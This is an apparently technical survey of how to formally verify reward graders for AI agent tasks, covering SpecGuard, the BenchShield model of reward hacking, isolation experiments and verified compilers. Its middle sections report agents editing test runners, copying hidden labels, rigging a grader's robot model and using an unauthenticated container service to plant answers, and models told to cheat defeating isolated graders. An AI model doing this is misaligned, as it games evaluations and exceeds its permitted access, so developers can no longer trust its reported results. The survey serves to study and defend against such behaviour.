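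A third error was in the condition for valid byte buffers, which tested the buffer's length instead of its capacity. It therefore allowed a buffer with a positive capacity but no allocated memory. Every correct buffer also satisfied this weaker condition, so the unit tests that used it kept passing. Priya and colleagues found the error only after they changed their model of memory allocation so that allocation could fail. Their report led Amazon to review all its proofs of this kind, and the review uncovered many more problems.

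The stub error was that the stub for deleting a hash table entry did not reduce the table's entry count. This hid a mistake in the proof's starting conditions, which allowed a table to hold more entries than its count. When Priya and colleagues put the real functions back, repeated deletions pushed the count below zero and exposed the mistake.

### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

In most coding tasks, the tests are the specification. If a test contradicts the written description, an agent can earn the reward only by departing from the description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to prove such a contradiction before any agent attempts the task. It uses Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, with a kernel that checks the proofs.

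1. A language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended output for any input.
2. A second agent, running the same language model, translates the tests into Lean. It records each test's inputs and the result the test demands, without correcting anything.
3. A third agent writes a connector, which turns each test's inputs into inputs for the function from step 1. If it cannot represent a test, it marks the test as unsupported.
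4. Lean runs the function on the inputs and compares the outputs with the demanded results. If every test is supported and at least one fails, the kernel certifies the conflict.

Write Spec(f) for the statement that a program f behaves as the first formalisation requires, and Test(f) for the statement that f passes the formalised tests. The certificate proves that

there is no f for which both Spec(f) and Test(f) hold.

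The proof is short because the function from step 1 gives exactly one output for each input. Any program that satisfies Spec must give that same output, so it fails any test the function fails. In one example, the description specifies four-digit years, so year 1 should appear as 0001, but an altered test checks for 001. Lean computes 0001, verifies that it differs from 001, and certifies that the test conflicts with Spec.

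The theorem is about the two formalisations. For it to show that the original task is broken, three conditions that Lean does not prove must also hold: the first formalisation matches the description, the second matches the tests, and the connector preserves each test's meaning.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered a test in each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the method certified 51.1% of the resulting conflicts, the highest rate of the four models tested. It detected 57.0% in total, including uncertified conflicts that appeared when the Lean function ran. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detected the most, 72.8%, and certified 49.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks and was inconclusive on 34.9%. When the same model judged the tasks directly, without formalising anything, it wrongly cleared 39.8%.

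With GPT-5.6 Sol, the method reported a conflict on unaltered tasks 6.0% of the time. The share of flags that are false depends on how common real conflicts are. If 50 tasks in 1,000 have one, the method would flag about 29 of them and 57 of the 950 sound tasks, so about two flags in three would be false.

A person with professional Lean experience audited 60 certificates for altered tasks, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from the two Anthropic models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same share of all GPT-5.6 Sol's certificates were faithful, about 41% of the conflicts, rather than 51.1%, would have a faithful certificate. However, 15 certificates are too few for a precise estimate.

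One audited certificate was vacuous. The altered test required an exception, but the Lean function could not represent one, so the connector always reported failure. The conflict was real, but the proof would have succeeded whatever the test required. Restoring the original test's requirement and checking that the certificate then fails would expose such a connector. Connectors caused 69% of the 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, and Lean's proof checking caused none.

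They also collected 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects. The method reported nine (eight with certificates), cleared one, and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

The method detects contradictions, so it does not find tests that are merely too weak. For example, a test that accepts any non-negative answer to the packing problem does not contradict the problem's description, because the right answer also passes.

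### Checks a reviewer can run

A vacuity test checks whether the proof depends on the property. The reviewer replaces each assertion with "false" and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, either no execution reaches the assertion or the assumptions contradict each other. The reviewer should also ask for at least one input that meets all the preconditions. The vacuity test would have caught Amazon's unreachable assertion, but not the multiplication error, because that assertion was reachable but wrong. The property "answer ≥ 0" also passes. Priya and colleagues found that compilers sometimes delete an unreachable assertion before the vacuity test can report it.

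One way to test whether a specification is too weak is to check whether deliberately wrong programs satisfy it. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automated this by making small changes to 794 verified Dafny programs and looking for changed versions that still verified. A manual review of some of these versions found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. A person has to do this review because some changes do not affect what a program does, so the changed version can verify even if the specification is strong.

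If a wrong program fails to verify, the specification does not necessarily rule it out. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* notes that a failed verification normally means "unknown", because the verifier may have been unable to find a proof. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating the specification directly on wrong outputs, but this works only for specifications that a computer can evaluate.

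Testing a specification on a finite set of wrong programs cannot show that it rejects every wrong program. If those programs are made by slightly changing the reference program, they also cannot reveal an error that the reference and the specification share. The reviewer should therefore write some wrong submissions from the task description, such as the unrepaired code, a constant answer and a solution that ignores an edge case, and check that the specification rejects them. The reviewer should also check that it accepts several correct solutions that differ from the reference, since a specification can be too strict.

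One check is to have two people or models formalise the same requirement independently, then compare the results with a verifier. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this on eligibility rules for clinical trials. One model wrote the rules as a Dafny specification, and another wrote a program that had to satisfy it. When both started from the same list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 programs verified at the first attempt, but this showed little because the shared list left no room for different readings of the rules. When the same model filled both roles and worked from the original text each time, 54 of 91 programs (59.3%) verified. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which called for a literal reading in one role and an interpretation in the other. Agreement fell from 78.6% for specifications with one to three conditions to 15.4% for those with eight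 or more.

Short, self-contained problems are easier. On 187 competition-style tasks, Biyani and Dvijotham proved 96.3% of their generated specifications equivalent to human-written ones.

The two versions also have to stay separate. In one of Maji's other pairings, the second model's program called the first model's specification and returned its result, so the program passed verification without providing an independent reading. A reviewer who wants a language model to do the comparison can first measure its accuracy on the benchmark in *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 3,234 labelled pairs of requirements and formal statements.

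When two formalisations of a requirement disagree, a person needs to reread the requirement to work out which is right. Two formalisations can also agree and both be wrong, if their writers misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. This is more likely when one model wrote both.

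## Comparing the model of the reward path with the running system

A theorem about a reward path covers only the channels in its model, and the model can miss some. Zheng and colleagues compared BenchShield's formal core with 314 recorded runs in which an agent hacked, or tried to hack, its reward. Some of those exploits would still work in a real system under a form of isolation that blocks them in the model.

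### The model and its seven conditions

BenchShield's TLA+ model is a finite state machine. Each state records the current phase of the run and a few facts, such as whether the agent has seen a protected file. The model has the five phases already described, from setup to collection of the reward, and a sixth for releasing logs and feedback. A program called TLC checks every reachable state. A model with six phases and ten yes-or-no facts, for example, has at most 6 × 2¹⁰ = 6,144 states.

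Six types of event change the state:

- someone gains sight of a resource
- someone changes a resource
- a declared object crosses to the grader
- the grader runs on a set of inputs
- the collector reads a score from some source
- the system releases something, such as a log

The model leaves out individual commands, system calls and network packets. Zheng and colleagues wanted a model small enough to search but detailed enough that a real run would provide evidence about each event. They reconstructed known attacks, asked which boundary each had crossed, and arrived at seven conditions.

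| Condition | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| I1, observation | The agent sees nothing protected | Hidden tests lie in the agent's container |
| I2, authority | The agent changes nothing that belongs to the grader | The agent edits the test runner |
| I3, handoff | Only declared artifacts reach the grader | An undeclared settings file travels with the patch |
| I4, provenance | The reward comes from the grader's own output | The collector reads a file the agent wrote |
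| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped checks earn nothing | A run that times out counts as a pass |
| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected and do not affect later runs | One rollout finds the files of the last |
| I7, meaning | The accepted result means what the designers intended | Copied answers pass as worked-out ones |

TLC checks I1 to I6. For I7, the model only records a question that someone must answer. In one task, the agent must group noisy billing records by customer. In one run, the agent built a program that inferred the groups from the records. In another, the agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them to the required format. In both runs, the agent submitted a valid file by the permitted route and earned full reward. As with the copied patches described earlier, a check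 on the submission alone cannot distinguish the two runs. A designer who knows about the public copy can forbid its use under I1. Proving I7 in general would take a formal statement of the designer's intent for every task, including how the agent may reach its answer.

### From the model to a real task

Someone has to connect the model's abstract resources to actual files. BenchShield does this with a task binding, a configuration that assigns each file, permission and handoff point a role in the model. In the billing task, the binding makes the labels private and the input records visible. It allows network access, but not to the published labels, and it names the file of customer groups as the only handoff. It also records the I7 question of whether the agent inferred the groups or copied them.

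BenchShield derives most of the binding from the task's files and the settings of the software that runs the task. Authors add what a program cannot infer, such as which files are meant to be submitted. They cannot use the binding to change the seven conditions, and leaving out a file that BenchShield has found does not hide it.

Before any agent runs, a static check turns the task into a graph of resources and the operations that connect them. It follows four kinds of influence through this graph: the agent's control, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs. If any of these can reach a place where a condition forbids it, the check reports the path. Language models add facts to the graph that a parser would miss, for instance that a setup file contains the answer. They may not delete anything from the graph.

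The run-time check then compares recorded events with the model and gives one of four verdicts:

- **Checked:** the binding, the events and the required evidence satisfy the checks that apply.
- **VectorExposed:** the task contains a possible exploit, but nothing shows that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation:** the evidence shows that the agent used, or tried to use, a forbidden route.
- **Inconclusive:** evidence is missing or contradictory, or the run contains something the checker does not support.

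None of this is a refinement proof. Zheng and colleagues rely on the evaluation software to show that real mounts, permissions and network controls behave as the model assumes. Their trusted base contains the host machine, the operating system, the container software, and BenchShield's own validator, enforcer, recorder, isolator and verdict code. They also trust the grader within its boundary, provided its inputs are valid. The language models that answer the I7 questions are outside the trusted base, although their answers can contribute to a verdict. BenchShield adds about 34,000 lines of Python, and a bug in the trusted part could produce a false "Checked".

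The recorder cannot observe agents' commands directly because they run inside the container, so it reconstructs them from the agents' tool calls. If the recorder cannot parse a command, the checker does not clear the run. However, if a program opens a raw network connection, that connection does not appear in the record.

### The recorded exploits

Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public runs across three benchmarks. Three annotators independently reviewed each one. They found reward hacking in 314 runs, which contained 419 exploit episodes.

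The corpus mixes spontaneous exploits with elicited ones, so the resulting 69% does not estimate how often agents cheat. Of the 456 runs, 383 come from maintainers' checks on tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of difficult computer work that includes "cheating agent runs" in its task review. An elicited exploit proves that an agent can cheat in a particular way, but gives little idea of how often an agent in training would do so.

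Many exploits combined several weaknesses. In 110 episodes, the first and last weaknesses in the chain differed, and in 106 of these they belonged to different classes. Chains began with seeing something protected (I1) 69 times and ended with it only 4 times. They began with an untrusted reward source or a mishandled failure (I4 or I5) 5 times and ended with one 77 times. Control of the grader's files led to a forged reward source in 24 cases, the most common transition, and to a failure that the grader accepted as a pass in another 21. Fixing one weakness can therefore stop an exploit without removing the weakness at the other end of the chain.

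Agents usually did legitimate work before cheating. The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%.

### How well the checks find them

The static check was compared with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to audit benchmarks for eight classes of flaw. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used BenchJack to find 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and to build exploits that scored almost perfectly on nine of them without solving any tasks.

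Given only the task files, BenchShield recovered 77–100% of the complete exploit chains, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23–94% for BenchJack. A chain counted as recovered if the tool identified which conditions the chain broke. These percentages pool five attempts; on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a single BenchShield attempt recovered 66% on average, compared with 77% for the five combined. BenchShield identified the actual channel less often, in 43–78% of cases, compared with 16–56% for BenchJack. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, BenchShield missed the channel more than half the time.

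The comparison puts BenchJack at a disadvantage because Zheng and colleagues turned off its exploit-building stage and translated its findings into their own seven conditions, where many had no equivalent. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so a tool that flagged every possible path would score well.

BenchShield's run-time check was tested on 144 runs across 60 tasks. It abstained on 18 runs and was right on 121 of the other 126, which gives the reported 96%. It was right on 84% of all 144 runs. None of the 60 deliberate exploits received "Checked", though two received "VectorExposed" and eight "Inconclusive".

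It also flagged three of the 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks. If only 1% of runs on such tasks were hacks, then at the same error rates it would flag about seven honest runs for every hack it caught. Giving zero reward to every flagged run would then mostly penalize honest work.

A language model given only the task, the transcript and the result was right on 36% of a separate sample of 40 runs. That is worse than tossing a coin, so the sample may have been unusually misleading, and the gap between 36% and 96% probably overstates the value of the extra evidence.

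### Six isolation mechanisms, measured one at a time

Zheng and colleagues evaluated each isolation mechanism in two ways. The formal model has a switch for each weakness, such as the agent's ability to read the grader's files. They turned off only the switches for the weaknesses that the mechanism closes, then had TLC search again. They also judged which of the 419 recorded episodes the mechanism would have made impossible. They counted a task package (the task's instructions, container definition and tests) as fixed on a condition only if the mechanism would have stopped every episode that used that condition.

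| Mechanism, used alone | Effect on the exposed packages |
|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | Removes 82–95% on each of I1 to I4, and some on I6 |
| Grader files hidden until grading | Removes most of what a separate environment removes on I1 |
| Read-only task files | Removes a third on I2; only narrows I3 and I4 |
| Agent runs without administrator rights | Removes about half on I1 and I2 |
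| Limits on system calls and privileges | Removes 2% |
| No outgoing network traffic | Removes 2% |

A separate grading environment was the only mechanism that removed any exposure on I3, I4 or I6. It carries over only the declared artifacts and leaves behind everything else the agent has altered. Read-only files are weaker because an agent can still change the software around them, such as the libraries that the tests load. Blocking the network did little because most of the recorded exploits were local. It could help much more on a task whose answers are online.

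The percentages are based on 178 packages, 146 of them from Terminal-Bench 3.0. Only 38 packages were exposed on I4, so each one changes the I4 result by almost three percentage points.

Separate grading also limits what a task can require. Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, introduced it in May 2026. The separate grader can check only copied artifacts, so it cannot check, for example, whether a process is still running in the agent's container (Harbor, 2026).

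Other experiments support combining defences. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks that altered the evaluation code and read the test data. Protecting the evaluation code stopped all of the alterations but none of the reads, and blocking access to the test data did the reverse. Using both defences stopped all the attacks. The scripts used only these two routes, so the experiment could not reveal a third.

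Patching exploits one at a time is a poor substitute for separation. Wang and colleagues found that patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when they ran BenchJack again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The patches that held were on benchmarks already designed with strong isolation and structured output.

### Why a blocked route can stay open

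In the model, a separate environment blocks I1, I3 and I4 completely, and I2 except for a clause about the network. It removed 82–95% of the recorded exploits. Zheng and colleagues attribute the rest to the abstraction gap, since the mechanism does what the model assumes but the model treats different things as the same.

For I1, the model has a class of public resources that the agent may read, including the prompt, the web and the task's own services, such as a mailbox the agent has to search. If one of these resources contains an answer, reading it is not a breach under the model, and moving the grader elsewhere does not remove the answer.

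On I3, the model treats a submitted artifact as a single object that either crosses the boundary or does not, and ignores the artifact's contents. In one task, the agent had to write a program that generated movements for a walking robot. The file it submitted also altered the grader's copy of the robot so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement pass the physical checks. The grader itself made this change when it ran the file, so even a complete log of system calls would attribute the change to the grader. The agent exploited the same simplification in the run that switched off a kernel check.

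The robot task violated the assumption that running a submission changes nothing the grader relies on. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair for a similar attack on a task involving GPU code. The repaired grader runs the submission in a separate directory, under an account that has few permissions and cannot change the reference program.

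### Why failure handling and meaning do not move

None of the six mechanisms removed any exposure on I5 or I7. Isolation limits who can reach the grader, while these two conditions concern how the grader interprets its input.

A grader is fail-open if an error can turn into a pass, and fail-closed if errors earn nothing. The example script in Harbor's *Task Structure* runs the tests and checks the exit code, a number that is zero when a program succeeds. It writes 1 to the reward file if the code is zero and 0 otherwise, so a test program that crashes with an error code produces a reward of 0. If the script instead wrote 1 at the start and replaced it with 0 when a test failed, a timeout before the replacement would leave the 1 in place, even if the script ran in a separate container.

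Even the safer script works only if a zero exit code means that every test ran. Zeng and colleagues encountered attacks that skipped tests or ended the program early, and fixed the grader by requiring every test to run. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives no credit for crashes, timeouts or running out of memory, and also logs attempts to cause them as exploits.

Isolating the grader does not change I7, because the billing agent's copied groups are the same file in either container, and isolation cannot show how the agent obtained them.

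### Agents that look for another route

The 82–95% figure is the share of past exploits that separation would have stopped. An agent whose first route is blocked may look for another, and the figure cannot include exploits that nobody has tried yet.

Zeng and colleagues tested this directly on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They moved grading to a separate environment and told three strong models to cheat, with three attempts per task. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

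| Attacking model | Given known exploits, before separation | Given known exploits, after | Given the grader's code, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 4.9% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 27.5% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 5.9% | 87.3% |

Separation stopped most of the documented exploits, consistent with Zheng and colleagues' count, but it barely hindered attackers who could read the grader's code. This was partly because the handoff transferred too much. On one task it included the whole working directory, so tests submitted by the agent could replace the real ones. The fix was to copy only the file the agent was supposed to change and to add tests that the grader owned.

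An automated loop of attacks and repairs reduced the last column to 59–72%. When Zeng and colleagues did not let the loop change the list of transferred files, 86.6% of Opus 5's individual attempts succeeded, compared with 63.1% for the full method. One proposed repair made the list too short by leaving out a file that a new, honest solution needed, and a fresh attempt at the task exposed the mistake.

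Agents that haven't been told to cheat are easier to stop from cheating. Thaman found that simple hardening cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had copied answers from a data file meant for the grader, but it solved the task honestly once it could no longer access the file.

Training lies between these experiments. The agent may have no instruction to cheat and no copy of the grader's code, but it gets far more than three attempts, and the algorithm reinforces any attempt that succeeds. A designer should therefore treat the results for known exploits as optimistic.

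### Finding the gap in another model

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest a procedure for any proof about a reward path.

1. **List what each part of the model stands for.** If the model has a class called "public", write down every real thing in it, such as the prompt, websites, mailboxes and databases. Do the same for each actor and each submitted object.
2. **Look for differences that could change the score.** A website with the answer on it differs from one without, and a submission that the grader executes differs from one that it only reads. BenchShield also merges several agents into one unless the binding separates them, so its verdicts do not cover secrets that those agents should keep from each other.
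3. **List what the model omits.** Inspect the running system as well as the task's files. In one run, an agent without administrator rights found that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside without a password. It used the service to place an answer in a directory it could not otherwise write to. The grader rejected the file and the reward was 0. The service appeared in none of the task's files, so the static check could not have found this channel. Limits on system calls and privileges closed this kind of escape.
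4. **Try to find a real route through each entry.** Give an attacking agent the grader's code and the list of transferred files. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from the attacker in their repair loop, 91.2% of Opus 5's later attempts succeeded against the repaired graders, compared with 63.1% when the attacker had it.
5. **Close the route, refine the model or narrow the claim.** Closing a route means changing the real system. Refining the model means splitting a class and running the proof again. If neither is practical, name the channel among the proof's assumptions.
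6. **Repeat after every repair, and check that honest solutions still pass.** Without checks on honest solutions, Zeng and colleagues' loop cut the success rate of honest attempts from 93.1% to 71.2%.

The list will probably remain incomplete. Zheng and colleagues' annotators could not assign 43% of the exploits to any of their categories of conditions that enable an exploit. About a fifth of the notes on these unassigned exploits described a pattern that the categories had missed, in which the grader loads a submitted file in a format that can run code.

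## Carrying the proof down to machine code

A proof about a grader normally concerns its source code or a model of it, but the processor runs machine code. Engineers connect the proof to the machine code in four main ways.

| Route | What links the proof to the machine code | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | One proof covers every program the compiler translates | The definitions of both languages, and any unverified stages at either end |
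| Extraction | A tool turns definitions in a proof assistant into an ordinary program | The tool, the ordinary compiler and the runtime |
| Translation validation | A checker compares each compiled program with its source | The language definitions, and the checker unless someone has verified it |
| Hand-written code | Tests compare the code with the model | Every input outside the tests |

### The theorem of a verified compiler

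CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language. Its developers proved in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) that its translation preserves the meaning of programs. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, writes S ⇓ B if program S can run with observable behaviour B, which covers the program's inputs and outputs and how it ends, if it ends. For a source program S and compiled code C, the guarantee is that if S is safe, then

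for every B, if C ⇓ B then S ⇓ B.

A program is safe if none of its possible runs performs an operation that the language leaves undefined. If the source program is safe, the compiled program's behaviours are among those the source allows. The source may allow other behaviours too, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates the parts of some expressions.

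Suppose an engineer has proved that a grader's source is safe and outputs 1 only if the log records n passes. Any behaviour of the compiled grader is also a behaviour of the source, so the compiled grader has both properties too.

Leroy proves the opposite direction first because it is easier. For each step of the source program, the compiled code takes matching steps with the same effect, so if S ⇓ B then C ⇓ B. C could still have other behaviours, so a second proof shows that the assembly code is deterministic, meaning that it has only one behaviour in a given environment. That behaviour must be B. According to CompCert's manual, the developers did this separately for 15 compilation passes and then joined the proofs.

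Observable behaviour does not include running time or memory use, so this theorem gives no guarantee about the timings of a grader that rewards fast code.

### Undefined behaviour

The restriction to safe programs allows the compiler to make more optimisations. If a program divides by zero but never uses the result, an optimising compiler may delete the division. The source program goes wrong but the compiled one does not, so the deletion would violate a theorem that lacked the restriction.

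AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* gives the example of a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The theorem allows the compiled program to write into unused space and end normally, or to overwrite the function's return address and continue somewhere unpredictable. It also allows the compiler to delete the write.

Suppose a grader copies each log line into a 256-byte buffer without checking the line's length. If a submission prints a longer line, the source program has undefined behaviour and the theorem no longer covers the reward. The source-level proof must therefore show that no submission can overflow the buffer.

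The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, according to *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The paper describes a case in which a routine rewrite of some C code introduced an undefined shift operation. Because the shift was undefined, the compiler turned a sandbox's safety check into an instruction that did nothing.

One remedy is to prove that the program has no undefined behaviour. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, also makes Astrée, which reports every possible runtime error in a C program, along with some false alarms. Another is to limit the damage. *SECOMP* (2024) describes a compiler that divides a C program into compartments. If one compartment has undefined behaviour, it can do no more harm to the program's safety properties than arbitrary C code with the same interface and privileges. An engineer could put the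 log reader in one compartment and the code that writes the reward in another. But a compromised log reader could still report that every test had passed, because its interface allows that.

A third option is to use a language with fewer undefined operations. Rust prevents many memory errors in ordinary code, but its standard library has about 7,500 functions marked "unsafe", meaning that programmers must do some of the compiler's checks themselves. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports a campaign to prove the library free of undefined behaviour. An automatic tool verified 11,970 of the library's 33,955 functions, or about 35%, but only 806 of the 4,645 unsafe functions it attempted, or about 17%. A failed attempt may simply mean that the function needs a stated precondition. The tool also does not check for data races or for violations of Rust's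 rules about overlapping pointers.

### Extraction and translation validation

In extraction, an engineer writes functions in a proof assistant, such as Coq, and proves theorems about them. A tool then removes the parts that serve only the proofs and translates the rest into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. CompCert's developers produce the compiler this way and link it with some hand-written OCaml.

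*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) shows how such hand-written code can contradict a theorem. In Coq, as in mathematics, a function called twice with the same argument gives the same result. If an engineer links a Coq function to OCaml code that returns the next value of a counter, Coq can prove that two calls return the same value, even though they return different values in the running program.

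A grader could easily contain this fault. Suppose the formal model of the grader says that a log file's text depends only on its name. The proof then assumes that two reads return the same text, but a process left over from the submission could change the file between the grader's format check and its count of the passes. Reading the file once and using that copy for both steps would avoid the problem.

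Translation validation checks each output of a compiler instead of verifying the compiler itself. A validator compares the source with the compiled code and accepts only if it can establish that they have the same meaning. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler combined with a verified validator gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler. The validator will reject some correct translations, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs have the same meaning. These rejections matter little for a grader, which engineers compile once and then run many times.

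The seL4 developers use this method to check the output of the widely used open-source compiler GCC. Monniaux and Boulmé quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, as saying that CompCert would not have completed the chain of proof because it uses a different logic and its assumptions about C might differ from those in the seL4 proofs. Such a difference would matter because two theorems about a program can be joined only if both are based on the same definition of what its language means.

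CompCert has a similar gap at its output end, because it passes its assembly code to an external assembler and linker. AbsInt's tool Valex compares the finished executable with CompCert's internal assembly code, but AbsInt lists Valex support only for PowerPC processors.

### Bugs in ordinary and verified compilers

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, which writes random C programs, to find out how compilers fail. Each program prints a checksum of its global variables at the end. The programs avoid undefined behaviour and don't depend on choices that C leaves to the compiler, so each one should print the same checksum with every correct compiler for the same kind of machine. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority's, that compiler is probably wrong.

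Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. Of the GCC and LLVM bugs, 23 appeared even with optimisation turned off. Developers fixed most of the reported GCC and LLVM bugs, so these counts describe the compilers of that time.

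Six of CompCert's wrong-code errors were in the front end, which converted the C text without a proof. Two more came from CompCert's definition of PowerPC assembly language, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit in 16 bits. CompCert produced larger numbers, and the assembler rejected them. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part of the compiler. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. Those tests did not cover floating-point arithmetic, strings or dynamic memory allocation, which Csmith could not yet generate.

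Monniaux and Boulmé examined the bugs found up to 2022 in CompCert and two of its variants. None was in the verified parts. Two were in elaboration, the stage that simplifies the parsed program and adds type information. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. For example, CompCert printed the arguments of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order, and one variant printed "and" where it should have printed "nand". Another bug made CompCert produce wrong code for copying blocks of memory on four processor architectures.

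Some errors were in definitions that the proof relies on. For several architectures, the definition of the assembly language omitted some registers that certain instructions overwrite. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that stored values in them, proved it correct, and obtained a compiler that produced wrong code.

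Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by extraction or by the way CompCert links to OCaml code, although academics give those risks much attention. They recommend checking the assembly definitions against real processors first.

### Verifying the bytes

CakeML, a functional programming language with a verified compiler, leaves fewer stages unproved. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) describes how the project began around 2012, when extraction tools gave users no theorem about the code they produced. CakeML's tools take a function defined in the proof assistant HOL4 through three steps.

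1. A translator writes a CakeML program and proves that it behaves like the original function.
2. The compiler runs inside the proof assistant. This produces a theorem that compiling this program gives a particular list of bytes.
3. The engineer combines this theorem with the compiler's correctness proof and any property already proved about the function. The result is a theorem about the bytes that does not mention the compiler.

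For the small grader described earlier, the theorem could be that these bytes, run on a log of n results, output 1 exactly when all n are passes. The developers also applied the method to the compiler itself, producing a verified compiler binary. CakeML's website lists six target architectures. For one of them, a small processor called Silver, the developers proved that the circuit description implements the instructions correctly.

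The general theorem allows the compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, because CakeML's lists and integers have no maximum size but a real machine's memory is limited. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), about a low-level language that uses part of the same compiler, similarly requires that the program have enough stack space. A fail-open grader, like the script described earlier that writes a 1 before testing, could therefore stop early and leave a false reward without contradicting the theorem. CakeML's developers have a method for proving how much memory a particular program needs, which can rule out this failure.

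A verified binary may still depend on unverified code to read its input. *Dandelion* (2022), a checker for approximations of mathematical functions, uses CakeML because some calculations were too slow inside the proof assistant, where a single multiplication could take six hours. The proof covers the binary's calculations but not the parser that reads the data. If a grader were built the same way, the code that reads the submission would be unverified.

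### The lean-zip experiment

In April 2026, an experiment tested lean-zip against an AI attacker. Lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports the experiment, in which a Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The experimenter also removed the optional links to the original C library.

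Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs, for about 19 hours. They covered six parts of the library, five that read compressed files or archives and one that compresses data. Claude also used tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour, and wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that caused crashes. The runs revealed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did reveal two faults outside it.

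- **An overflow in the language runtime.** The runtime is C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To allocate memory, it added a fixed amount to the requested length. For extremely large lengths the sum wrapped round to a small number, so the program could write past the end of the memory it received. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime is correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the repair, which turns such an overflow into an out-of-memory error.
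- **A denial of service in the archive parser.** The parser read a length from the archive and tried to allocate that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A false length could therefore crash the program. No theorem covered the parser. The standard unzip program makes the comparison first.

This is good evidence that the code is robust, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, while the fuzzers mostly supplied files that other programs had made or altered. The tools looked for crashes and memory errors, not for wrong output. Much of the memory safety comes from Lean's design, which would also protect unverified Lean code. The theorem would hold for a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged, although lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.

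### When the model and the compiled code disagree

Lean's runtime also replaces some functions with faster hand-written versions. The Lean Language Reference's *Strings* explains that theorems about strings refer to a logical model, while compiled programs use a separate representation. Lean does not require a proof that the two behave alike.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a function whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. The function, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, cuts a piece out of a string. If the starting position was far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled function returned the whole original string.

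Lean lets users prove some statements by running compiled code. Because one function's compiled code gave a different answer from its definition, Trail of Bits could prove a contradiction, and from that any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. A proof of this kind assumes that the compiled code is correct, and Lean lists that assumption when a user asks what the theorem depends on. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the function's result within five days.

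Checking a proof's list of assumptions does not protect a program that calls such a function. Suppose a verified grader reads a test result from a log at a position the submission supplies, and a theorem shows that a position beyond the end of the log earns nothing. If the proof does not run compiled code, the compiler will not be listed among its assumptions. But with this bug, the compiled grader could have received the whole log when given such a position, and found the word "passed" somewhere in it.

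Users had reported at least three similar problems over the previous year. In *Miscompilation (incorrect code) in new compiler*, Pîrlea (2025) described a function whose behaviour depended on whether Lean had also compiled a similar function. Irving (2025) reported that the kernel and the compiled code gave different values for a 64-bit integer, and a developer fixed the bug within hours.

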